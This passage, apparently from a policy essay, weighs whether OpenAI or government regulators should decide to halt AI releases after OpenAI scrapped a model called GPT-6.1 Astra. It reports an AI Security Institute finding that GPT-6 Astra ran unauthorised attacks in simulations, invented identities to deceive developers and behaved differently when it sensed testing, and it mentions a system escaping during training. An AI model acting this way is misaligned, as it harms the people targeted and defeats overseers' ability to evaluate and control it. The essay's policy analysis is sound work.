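| Who can end it | Scientists and the public, through governments | OpenAI |
| Main danger | It may never end, even if the systems are safe | It may end too soon |

OpenAI's decision is a good example of a limited response to a well-supported worry. OpenAI made it without requiring proof that GPT-6.1 Astra would cause a catastrophe, but describing another scenario would not be enough to block the next model.

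However, OpenAI set the standard and also judged whether the model met it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for the decision but calls it negligent to rely on any private company to make it. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals have a strong incentive to release their own models first. Outsiders can't tell from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra alone whether the behaviour improved or the standard changed.

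A comparison with the previous model would be a weak standard anyway. The day before Jackson's article, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some of them it invented identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A new model could match that record and still be dangerous.

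Requiring a consensus takes the decision away from the company, but experts may never reach one. The earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that they won't agree about the risks of AI, because the two camps have different worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile. A few holdouts wouldn't prevent a "broad" consensus, but a field that stayed evenly split would, and the ban would then continue even if the more optimistic half were right.

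Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A regulator could apply a published standard, hear objections and give a decision by a fixed date without needing the whole field to agree. This would suit a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI could test before release. If a system might escape during training, the regulator would have to decide before training began, when the developer would have no results from that system.
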